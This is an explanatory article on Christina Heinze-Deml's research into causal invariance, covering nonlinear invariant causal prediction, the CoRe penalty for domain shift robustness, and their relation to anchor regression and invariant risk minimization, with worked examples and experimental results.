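# Christina Heinze-Deml's work on causal invariance and its influence on robust machine learning

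## Distribution shift and the idea of an invariant predictor

Christina Heinze-Deml is a statistician and machine learning researcher who has studied how to build predictors that keep working when the data change. Two papers from 2017 form the core of that work. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) took an existing method for finding the causes of a variable and extended it to nonlinear relationships. A journal version followed in 2018. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) proposed CoRe, a training penalty meant to make image classifiers depend less on features such as brightness and image quality. Its final version appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021, according to the publication list *Christina Heinze-Deml*. She wrote both papers at the Seminar for Statistics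 of ETH Zurich, where Nicolai Meinshausen also worked, while Jonas Peters was at the University of Copenhagen. Apple's page about its work at the conference, *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025* (2025), lists her as an author with no outside affiliation, so she had apparently joined Apple by then.

Both papers deal with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and minimizes the average error. It uses any input feature that helps on that data, including features with a spurious correlation to the target, one that can vanish or reverse in other data.

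Using CelebA, a collection of face photographs, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen deliberately made the training pictures of people with glasses lower in quality than those of people without. A five-layer neural network learned to tell the two groups apart, with 2% error on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers reversed the link, so that the people with glasses had the better pictures, the error rose to 65%, worse than guessing. They also cite an example of such a link arising by accident, from a 2017 analysis by Kuehlkamp and colleagues of systems that predict a person's gender from a picture of the iris. Accuracy dropped on pictures without cosmetics because the systems had mostly learned to detect mascara.

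A spurious correlation is hard to spot in a single pool of data, but it may become visible when the data come from several environments. An environment is a setting, such as a place, a time or an experiment, that supplied part of the data. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, with each data point labelled by country. The ten countries are the observed environments, and the aim is to predict well in all other countries too. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine two sets of cow pictures, with green pasture in 80% of one set and 90% of the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which is a sign that it may be spurious. Pooling the pictures hides this variation. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that researchers routinely discard such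 information, as the makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, did when they shuffled the writers to give the training and test sets similar mixes.

### Causal models and worst-case error

Specifying which changes a predictor should withstand requires an account of how the data arise. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The direct causes of the target variable are called its causal parents. An intervention changes one or more of the equations. For example, setting a variable to 5 replaces its equation with the constant 5 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In this framework, a new environment is the same system after some intervention, and the analyst need not know which one.

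Distributional robustness turns the wish for a reliable predictor into an optimization problem: minimize the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. With inputs X, target Y, a linear predictor with weights b and squared error as the loss, the problem is to

choose b to minimize the maximum, over all distributions F in the set 𝓕, of E_F[(Y − bᵀX)²].

The solution depends on which distributions 𝓕 contains. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) describe two extreme choices in *Anchor regression*. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares. If it contains the distributions produced by every intervention on the inputs, and none on the target, the solution is the vector of causal coefficients, which are the weights in the target's structural equation.

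Suppose the target's equation is Y = βᵀX + noise, and an intervention sets all the inputs at once to some values x. A predictor with weights b then has expected squared error ((β − b)ᵀx)² plus a term for the noise. Unless b equals β, the first term can be arbitrarily large, depending on x. With b = β, it is zero for every x and only the noise term is left, so the causal model is the only one whose error stays bounded under all such interventions.

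Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version stated without reference to causes. Suppose a subset of the inputs is invariant, meaning that the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in every environment. Then the best prediction from that subset alone minimizes the worst-case error over all distributions that share the invariance.

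Arjovsky and colleagues offer an example small enough to work through by hand. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Least squares on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(s + 1) and X₂ the weight s/(s + 1). For each choice of inputs, the table gives the weights and the expected squared error in the environment that supplied the data.

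| Inputs | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Error at s = 10 | Error at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Judged by training error, X₂ is a far better input than X₁. It is a nearly clean copy of Y, and adding it to X₁ cuts the error at s = 10 by a factor of eleven. But only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments. If the two-input predictor keeps its weights from s = 10 and an intervention fixes X₂ at 0, its error rises from 0.909 to about 18, compared with 10 for the predictor that uses X₁ alone. If X₂ is fixed at a million, the two-input predictor's error exceeds 800 billion, while the other predictor's error is still 10. The ranking can also change without an intervention on X₂. If s falls to 0.1, the two-input predictor with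 the same weights has an error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for the predictor that uses X₁ alone.

The table also shows that the causal predictor does much worse than least squares on the training distribution, where it can never do better. Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard protection against arbitrarily strong interventions as too conservative for most uses, since real perturbations are seldom that large. That seems right for this example, because someone confident that X₂ will go on tracking Y would be foolish to discard it. But invariance can also improve average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a similar system in which the strength of the link from Y to its effect varies at random between environments. When that strength averages zero, the invariant predictor beats pooling on average as well as in the worst case. Otherwise, it beats pooling on average only if the strength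 varies enough.

A harder problem is that an analyst can check whether a relationship is stable across the observed environments, but can only assume that it will be stable in the next one. More training data does not remove the need for this assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state it openly, and add that they think no useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without one like it.

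### Linear invariant causal prediction

The discussion so far assumes that the causal parents are known. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, showed how to look for them in data from several environments. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), appeared in a journal in 2016 and is the starting point for Heinze-Deml's nonlinear version. It tests every subset of the inputs to see whether the target has the same distribution given that subset in all environments. In the linear case, this means the same regression weights and the same distribution of the residuals, the errors left after the regression. ICP then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If no subset passes, it returns no variables.

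A variant of the example shows why the last step matters. The noise in Y now has variance 10 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ differs, at 10 in one and 20 in the other. With enough data, the empty subset fails because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 30 in the other. X₂ alone also fails, because its weight changes from 0.952 to 0.968. X₁ alone passes, and so does the pair X₁ and X₂, with weights of 0.091 and 0.909 in both environments, because the equations for Y and X₂ are the same in both. But a predictor that used the pair would fail if an intervention changed X₂. The two passing subsets share only X₁, the true parent.

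If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, say 5%, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable that ICP reports is a causal parent. This holds because the full set of parents passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, the intersection of accepted subsets cannot contain anything outside it. Peters and colleagues do not need to know which variables the interventions act on, only that none of them act on the target.

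ICP can meet this guarantee and still find nothing. With a single environment, the empty subset passes and ICP identifies no causes. Bühlmann describes a test on yeast, with activity measurements for 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples from unmodified yeast, and the other of 1,479 samples, each with a single gene deleted. ICP returned just eight significant effects, six of which were genuine strong effects of a deletion.

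Violated assumptions tend to shorten the list further. In the original example with s = 10 and s = 20, the noise in Y itself changes, so even X₁ alone fails the residual test and ICP returns nothing, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. Bühlmann notes that the reported variables may then be indirect causes, and even this weaker guarantee requires faithfulness, the condition that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. The search also becomes impractical with many variables, since 30 inputs already have more than a billion subsets, so the analyst has to screen the variables first.

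Economists had linked causality to invariance long before the 2016 paper. Bühlmann credits Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that a model built on causal variables stays invariant when other parts of the system change, a property later called autonomy or modularity. He credits the 2016 paper, which he co-wrote, with the reverse step of inferring causes from observed invariance. Heinze-Deml was not an author of that paper, and the invariance principle, the intersection and the guarantee all predate her papers. Peters and colleagues had also already written their assumption for a general function and discussed a nonlinear extension. They left open how to test reliably for invariance when the relationship can take any shape, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues took up that problem.

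### Causal and anticausal prediction

ICP suits data in which some of the inputs could be causes of the target, but much of machine learning is not like that. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues illustrated the distinction with a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so a classifier that reads the digit predicts the cause from the effect. They called this anticausal prediction and remarked that it is everywhere in machine learning. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), the idea arose around 2009 or 2010, from the hope that classifiers would inherit the stability of causal mechanisms and the discovery that most of them did not use causes as inputs.

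The direction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. When the inputs are causes, a change in their distribution therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the target given the inputs. This benign case is called covariate shift. Even here, they warn that a rule fitted to finite data may need adjusting, since it may fit well only where the training inputs were dense.

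In the anticausal direction, the distribution of the image given the class is stable, but the classifier needs the probability of the class given the image, which by Bayes' rule also depends on how common each class is. Suppose 10% of attempts to write a 7 and 5% of attempts to write a 1 produce the same smudged stroke. If the two digits are equally common, the stroke is a 7 with probability two thirds. If 1s become four times as common as 7s, that probability falls to one third, even though people still write each digit the same way.

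Image classification therefore fits badly with the worst-case argument. If an object's true class causes the picture, no pixel is a causal parent of the class, and a predictor restricted to causal parents would have to ignore the picture. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge that the direction depends on where the labels come from. The picture is a cause of the label when a person labels an existing picture, but they adopt the other reading, in which people set out to photograph a given object and the object comes first. They also see no sense in guarding against every possible intervention on an image, because a classifier should use the shape that makes an object recognizable. The set 𝓕 they chose for CoRe is therefore much narrower than the one that makes causal coefficients optimal. It allows shifts in features such as brightness, color or posture, and holds the rest fixed given the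 class and the identity of the object.

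## Nonlinear invariant causal prediction and the CoRe penalty

Linear ICP can name the wrong variables when the true relationship is curved. Heinze-Deml and colleagues constructed a case in which the environment shifts X₁, X₁ causes the target Y, and both influence X₂:

- Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + η_Y
- X₂ = 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + η₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + η_Y + η₂, so Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5(η_Y − η₂). The noise terms η_Y and η₂ are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, so their difference is independent of their sum. A linear regression on both inputs therefore leaves residuals with the same distribution in every environment, while a linear regression on X₁ alone does not capture the curve and fails the test. With enough data, linear ICP accepts only the pair and incorrectly identifies X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause of Y.

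### Testing invariance without assuming linearity

The nonlinear version keeps the search over subsets and replaces the test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues treat the environment as a variable E, either a label or a continuous quantity, and assume that E is neither a direct cause of Y nor affected by it. For each subset S of the inputs, they test the hypothesis

H_S: Y is independent of E given X_S.

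If H_S is true, the environment carries no information about Y beyond what the inputs in S provide. As before, the output Ŝ is the intersection of the subsets S for which H_S is not rejected.

The guarantee of linear ICP also holds in the nonlinear case. Without hidden variables, E can influence Y only through the set of true parents, S\*, so the hypothesis for S\* is true. If the test's false rejection rate is at most α, then P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ P(S\* accepted) ≥ 1 − α.

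The method depends on how H_S is tested, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six tests. One uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are, and another looks for structure left in the residuals. Two more compare predictions, because if H_S is true, adding E should not improve a prediction of Y from X_S, and adding Y should not improve a prediction of E from X_S. The last two fit a single model to the pooled data and compare its errors across environments. Heinze-Deml's R package *nonlinearICP* implements the method.

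The invariant residual distribution test did best overall in the simulations. It fits one flexible curve to the data from all environments and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in each. The most reliable variant checks for equal means and variances. The test assumes that noise is added to the curve with a constant spread, and it works only when the environments are separate categories. It can also miss a real difference between environments. For example, Y might be X plus noise in one environment and −X plus the same kind of noise in another of equal size, with X symmetric around zero. The pooled fit is then flat and the residuals have the same distribution in both environments, even though the relationship has reversed.

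### Fertility data and defining sets

The main real-data example uses United Nations figures on national fertility rates. The nine possible causes include infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita and the urban share of the population, and the six continents serve as environments. To check infant mortality with the residual distribution test, an analyst would fit one curve predicting fertility from infant mortality across all continents. If the residuals were higher in Africa than in Europe, infant mortality alone would fail the test.

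For the published results, Heinze-Deml and colleagues used a close relative, invariant conditional quantile prediction. It fits curves for several quantiles of fertility instead of one for the average, and checks whether countries exceed each curve equally often on every continent. At α = 0.1, three subsets passed:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

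No variable appears in all three sets, so ICP returns the empty set. Because the two mortality rates are so highly correlated, either can replace the other, and the intersection contains neither.

Defining sets recover some of the lost information. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted subset, and would no longer do so if any of its variables were removed. The set of true parents is accepted with probability at least 1 − α, so a defining set contains at least one true parent with at least that probability. The smallest defining set is infant mortality and under-five mortality. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is a cause of fertility, but the data do not determine which. The other six defining sets each combine under-five mortality with two of the economic and social variables.

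The accepted models can also predict the effect of an intervention. Heinze-Deml and colleagues took the union of the models' confidence intervals. This union contains the true effect with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the test may reject the true parents or their interval may miss the true effect, each with probability at most α. For Nigeria in 1993, changing either mortality rate alone had no consistent effect across the models, but raising both together increased predicted fertility in every model.

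They checked the intervals against real outcomes by leaving out one continent at a time and predicting each of its countries' change in log fertility from 1973 to 2008. The table gives the share of countries whose actual change fell inside the interval. The random forest, a standard nonlinear regression method, used all nine inputs. The last row shows the result of predicting the average change on the other continents.

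| Method | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% | Nominal 80% | Nominal 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Average change elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Nonlinear ICP is the only method that reaches the nominal coverage at every level. The random forest's intervals are far too narrow, which would mislead anyone who used them to judge a policy. But the simple average's coverage is closer to the nominal rate at 95% and 90%, and a union of intervals tends to be wide, which raises coverage whether or not the causal model is right. The causal reading also assumes that continent affects fertility only through the listed inputs and that no important common cause is missing. Heinze-Deml and colleagues say that the second assumption "can and should be debated" for these data. For instance, they left out measures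 of changing ideas about family size, partly because such measures are hard to obtain.

### How often the method finds the parents

Heinze-Deml and colleagues evaluated nonlinear ICP in 27,478 simulations on a fixed graph of six variables, where the true parents were known. They varied the sample size, the shape of the relationships, the noise and the interventions. With all six tests, the share of runs that identified a false parent stayed close to or below the nominal 5%, but the method often identified no parents at all.

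They measured power by Jaccard similarity, the number of variables that the estimated and true sets share divided by the number in either set. It is 1 for a perfect answer, including a correct empty set. Most tests averaged about 0.4, but two of the six targets had no parents, so the empty set was correct for them and their average was above 0.95. The other four must have averaged only a little over 0.1. Similarity reached about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. A baseline that ignored the data and returned the empty set 95% of the time had an overall average not much below the real tests', although it did much worse on the targets with parents.

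Part of the loss comes from the intersection, because when a target has three parents, a subset of them often passes the test by itself and the intersection drops the rest. A parent that no environment intervenes on can also look just like noise. For one target, power even fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000, because small biases in the fitted curves became statistically significant and the test rejected the true parents too often. This seldom produced a false claim, since rejecting the true set usually leaves an empty intersection or, by luck, one that contains only true parents. Heinze-Deml and colleagues recommend the linear version when there are strong reasons to believe the relationships are linear, since they expect it to have more power.

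### The difficulty of the tests and the search

No choice of test can remove the problem entirely. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that Shah and Peters published in 2020. If a test keeps its false rejection rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, then its power, the probability of detecting a real dependence, is also at most α against every continuous alternative.

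In their example, two quantities, A and B, each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus their own noise. A and B are independent given C, but a test that does not use that digit will show them to be strongly dependent and C to be irrelevant. A usable test must therefore assume that the distribution changes smoothly with the conditioning variables. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cited an early version of the theorem in 2018, and it is one reason they relied on simulations to compare their tests.

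He and colleagues doubt that such contrived cases explain why tests fail so often in practice. Studying kernel tests, they traced false rejections to errors in the regressions that remove the influence of the conditioning variable. If those regressions were exact, a valid test with real power would exist. If their errors stay fixed while the test sample grows, the test will almost surely reject a true hypothesis. The experiments did not involve ICP, but the mechanism matches the loss of power at 5,000 observations. False rejections matter particularly for ICP because its guarantee depends on accepting the true hypothesis about the true parents.

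Searching over subsets is a separate difficulty that would remain even with a perfect test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers the linear case with only two environments and all covariances known exactly. It proves that deciding whether any subset of the inputs gives the same nonzero regression weights in both environments is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do this in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. The proof translates a type of logic puzzle known to be hard into pairs of covariance matrices, so that a solution to the puzzle corresponds to an invariant subset.

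The problem remains hard even when the data suffice to identify the invariant solution, and even under the stricter form of invariance that ICP tests. This worst-case result hardly matters for the fertility data, where nine inputs give only 512 subsets. For larger problems, it suggests that screening the variables or adding assumptions is unavoidable. Gu and colleagues assume that the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which lets their penalized regression recover the causal weights with moderate computation.

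### The CoRe penalty

CoRe needs neither an independence test nor a search over subsets. It also does without environment labels, because Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen assume that nobody recorded which domain each picture came from. Instead, some pictures carry an ID variable, a label saying that they show the same object or person. The model behind the method has five parts:

- the class Y depends on the unobserved domain and noise
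- the ID depends on the class and noise
- the core features are a function of the class and the ID
- the style features are a function of the class, the ID and noise, plus a shift Δ that can differ between domains
- the image is a function of the core and style features

Two pictures with the same class and ID therefore have the same core features, and any difference between them is a difference of style. If a classifier gives them different scores, it must be using style. CoRe penalizes exactly this. With model parameters θ, it chooses

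θ to minimize (average training loss) + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ Vⱼ.

A group contains all the pictures with the same class and ID, m is the number of groups, and Vⱼ is the variance of the predictions within group j. A picture without a partner forms its own group, with zero variance. The predictions are logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

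Suppose a training set has five pictures, two of which show the same person with glasses. The network gives these two the logits 3 and 1. Their mean is 2, and their variance is ((3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)²)/2 = 1. Each of the other three pictures forms its own group and contributes zero. The penalty is the average over the four groups, 1/4 = 0.25, and training adds 0.25λ to the loss. If the network gave both pictures a logit of 2, the penalty would be zero. Logits of 3 and 1 for two different people would add no penalty, so the network can still tell people apart. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also define versions that use the standard deviation instead of the variance, or the loss instead of the prediction.

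### Two robustness theorems

The first theorem concerns logistic regression under arbitrarily strong shifts in style, with a score θᵀx for image x. It assumes that style enters the image linearly, as W times a vector of style features, where the matrix W has full rank. The training data must vary in every style direction within each class and ID, and must include at least as many grouped examples as style features. Under these conditions, ordinary training has infinite worst-case loss, while CoRe's worst-case loss with an infinitely large λ approaches the lowest achievable value as the sample grows.

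In this linear setting, the scores of two pictures in the same group differ by θᵀW(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are their style features. An infinite penalty forces every such difference to zero. If the style differences span all directions, then θᵀW = 0, and no later change in style can affect the score. Ordinary training leaves the score partly dependent on style, so a large enough shift in style can make the loss arbitrarily large.

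The second theorem concerns small shifts and applies to other models and losses, provided the expected loss changes smoothly as the style shifts. Let ξ be the size of the largest shift to guard against, relative to the variation in style in the training data. To first order, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary expected loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups, so the right penalty weight is λ = √ξ. The standard deviation appears because a model whose loss varies a lot between pictures of the same object would also do worse if the style shifted further.

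This gives λ a meaning but little guidance on how to choose it, since nobody knows the size of future shifts. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest raising λ until the loss on held-out data starts to increase considerably. They also warn that the approximation may break down for larger shifts and that it applies to an infinite sample. Neither theorem covers a deep network facing a large change in posture or lighting, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

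### Image experiments

The main experiment again uses the photographs of people with and without glasses, where reversing the link between glasses and image quality raised an ordinary network's error from 2% to 65%. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained on 20,000 pictures, 5,000 of them grouped, and tried two ways of forming groups. The error on the reversed data fell to 29% when they paired different photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and to 13% when they paired each photograph with a copy of itself at a different quality. The copies work better because only the quality differs within a pair, while two photographs of a person also differ in pose, background and other features. Adding the same copies to the training data without the penalty left the error at 65%.

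The table lists these results with those from the other tests that reversed or altered a style feature. Each pair of numbers gives the error of ordinary training, then the error with CoRe.

| Task | Style feature | Grouped examples | Error on unshifted data | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, photos of the same person | Image quality | 5,000 | 2% → 13% | 65% → 29% |
| Glasses, altered copies | Image quality | 5,000 | 2% → 7% | 65% → 13% |
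| Glasses, photos of the same person | Brightness | 2,000 | 4% → 6% | 37% → 25% |
| Adult or child, stick figures | Movement | 50 | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
| Man or woman | Wearing glasses | 500 | 2% → 6% | 39% → 24% |

In every case, CoRe reduced the error on shifted data but lost some accuracy on unshifted data. This loss is expected under the theory, because image quality helped to predict glasses in the training distribution. The loss was largest in the first row, where ordinary training would have been a much better choice for someone who expected no shift.

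The stick-figure experiment needed little grouping. In the training pictures, children moved a lot and adults stood still, while height was the reliable cue. Grouping 50 pairs of pictures, each showing the same figure in slightly different poses, among 20,000 images reduced the error on energetic adults and still children from 41% to 9%. However, these are simple synthetic drawings with a single style feature built in, and the tests on photographs in the table used between 500 and 5,000 grouped examples.

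An experiment on telling men from women shows that the ID labels matter. In training, most of the men wore glasses and most of the women did not. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen penalized the variance among all pictures of the same class, without using identity, the error on data with this pattern reversed did not improve. This is probably because glasses vary little within each class, so the penalty does little to reduce the network's reliance on them. Penalizing the variance of all predictions together did not help either. Better features were also not enough. A classifier built on Inception V3, a large network already trained on other images, still had an error of 30% on the reversed data, which CoRe reduced to 22%.

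CoRe can also help when no shift has been deliberately introduced between the training and test data. In five small training sets, each with about 290 photographs of ten people, it lowered the glasses classifier's error on new people from 18–26% to 15–21%. With so few people, a network can learn chance associations between glasses and, say, a dark background. Comparing photographs of the same person exposes some of these associations.

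CoRe's main practical limit is that it needs ID labels, which many datasets lack. Without them, there are no groups, so the penalty is zero and CoRe reduces to ordinary training. The examples within a group must also differ in the style features that will later shift. For example, fifty thousand pairs of photographs taken in the same light would not train a network to ignore brightness.

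## How the two methods relate to anchor regression and invariant risk minimization

CoRe relies on several pictures of the same object. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and Peter Bühlmann developed with Meinshausen and Peters, relies on anchors. These are outside variables, such as the place or laboratory batch of a measurement, that influence the system and receive no influence from it. An analyst needs them for training but not for prediction. Let R = Y − bᵀX be the residual of a linear predictor with weights b, and let P_A R be the part of R that a linear regression on the anchors explains. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose

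b to minimize E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²].

At γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, and the solution is the least squares estimate. At γ = 0, only the part unrelated to the anchors counts, which is equivalent to removing the anchors' influence from X and Y before the regression. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which uses only the variation in X that the anchors produce. That estimate equals the causal coefficients if the anchors affect Y only through X.

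In an example from the same paper, the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden variable H affects both the input and the target:

- X = A + H + ε_X
- Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

H and the two noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but H makes X look more influential than it is. With weight b, the residual is (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y. The anchor explains only the first term, so the objective is

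γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

and b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) minimizes it. Now suppose that an outside force replaces A with a constant t. The expected squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The solution for γ = 5 therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error over all shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, in either direction.

| γ | Weight on X | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
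|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| ∞ (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error everywhere, but it is the worst of the four without a shift and the best only when the shift is large.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for any linear structural causal model in which the anchors are independent of the noise. The objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v with vvᵀ ≼ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, where the matrix M contains the anchors' direct effects and ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The objective therefore bounds the predictor's expected squared error under shifts in the directions in which the anchors already move the system, up to √γ times their strength in training. It gives no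 bound for shifts in other directions, however large γ is.

Unlike the environments in ICP, anchors may act directly on the target or on hidden variables. The causal coefficients are then no longer identifiable, but they may not give the best predictions either. In a second example, where the shift acts on a hidden common cause, the causal coefficient predicted worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size.

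### Variation between groups and within groups

If the anchor in anchor regression is a category, such as the hospital that supplied the data, P_A R is the average residual in each hospital. A γ above 1 adds a penalty on differences between hospitals, while errors that vary among patients in the same hospital keep their ordinary weight. CoRe does the opposite, penalizing variation within a group but not differences between groups.

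The two penalties differ because they group the data differently. Patients in one hospital share an environment, so a predictor whose average error changes from hospital to hospital is sensitive to the environment. Within a CoRe group, only style varies, while differences between groups include the differences between classes, which the classifier needs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen checked that their penalty acts selectively. In their small-sample glasses experiment, a larger CoRe penalty reduced the variance within groups relative to the variance between them. A ridge penalty, which shrinks all the network's weights, reduced both variances without lowering their ratio.

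Both methods tie the penalty weight to the size of the shift relative to variation in the training data. In anchor regression, γ is the largest squared shift relative to the variation that the anchors produce. CoRe's weight is the square root of a similar ratio for style, because its penalty is a standard deviation. The anchor result is exact for linear models and shifts up to the limit set by γ, while CoRe's result covers nonlinear models, but only approximately and for small shifts.

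### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses environment labels, as ICP does, but learns features instead of selecting variables. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w that uses those features. With Rᵉ as the expected loss in environment e, they choose

Φ and w to minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.

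For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the constraint means that the same feature values have the same average label in every environment where they occur. A representation that keeps the grass behind a cow violates the constraint, because the probability of a cow given the same grass differs between environments.

The constraint contains a separate optimization for every environment, which makes the problem hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, folds the classifier into Φ, multiplies the output by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and chooses

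Φ to minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the predictor X₁ has zero gradient in both environments. For a predictor c·X₂ with nonzero c, the gradient is zero only at c = 0.952 in one environment and only at c = 0.976 in the other, so the penalty is always positive.

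Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are wrong, so the shape of a digit predicts its label at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the color agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in testing. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on gray images.

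The comparison favored IRMv1, whose training settings were chosen partly by test performance while ERM's were arbitrary, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out. With random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on this task. But selecting a model by its training objective alone gave a test loss notably worse than always predicting zero.

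### The objections to ICP

Arjovsky and colleagues raise four objections to the linear ICP of Peters and colleagues. The method assumes a meaningful causal graph over the observed variables, which is awkward when the variables are pixels. It handles only linear models, and its search grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also requires residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, a condition that fails when the noise in the target varies between environments.

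Nonlinear ICP addresses only the objection about linearity, since it still needs measured variables that could be causes and still searches subsets of them. Its hypothesis that the target Y is independent of the environment given the chosen inputs is also false when the noise level changes across environments, because the environment then carries information about the spread of Y. IRM tolerates such changes because it requires only the conditional average of Y to be stable, but it lacks ICP's limit on the probability of naming a false cause. CoRe avoids a causal graph over pixels by placing the causal structure among unobserved core and style features.

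The researchers knew of one another's work. Arjovsky and colleagues cite nonlinear ICP and work by Peters and colleagues for the link between invariance and causation, and list CoRe among machine learning papers on similar questions. They also thank Heinze-Deml and Peters for their help. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen thank Arjovsky for comments and discussions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues cite CoRe as work on robustness under "noise scaling". These citations and acknowledgments do not show that any of the methods was derived from another.

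### Which relationship stays fixed

IRM assumes that the distribution of the label given the features is stable, while CoRe assumes a stable distribution of the core features given the label and the ID. The two kinds of stability coincide on Colored MNIST because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that methods that match the features within each class across environments could also solve that task.

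The two assumptions have different consequences when class frequencies change. In the earlier example of a smudged stroke, the probability that it was a 7 fell when 1s became more common. If such a change occurs between training environments, IRM's constraint rules out the stroke, even though it is a good feature. CoRe's model allows class frequencies to differ between domains, so the stroke remains a core feature. But CoRe does not correct the probabilities for this change, and its robustness theorems cover only shifts in style.

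The reverse can happen when people label existing images. Suppose annotators label a clean stroke as a 7 in 90% of cases and an ambiguous one in 60%. If the share of ambiguous strokes rises from 50% to 80%, the probability of the label given the stroke stays the same, so IRM's assumption holds. But among strokes labelled 7, the ambiguous share rises from 40% to 73%. CoRe does not compare these shares across environments, so it would not necessarily discard the stroke. Its model would still be wrong, because it treats the core features as a fixed function of label and ID.

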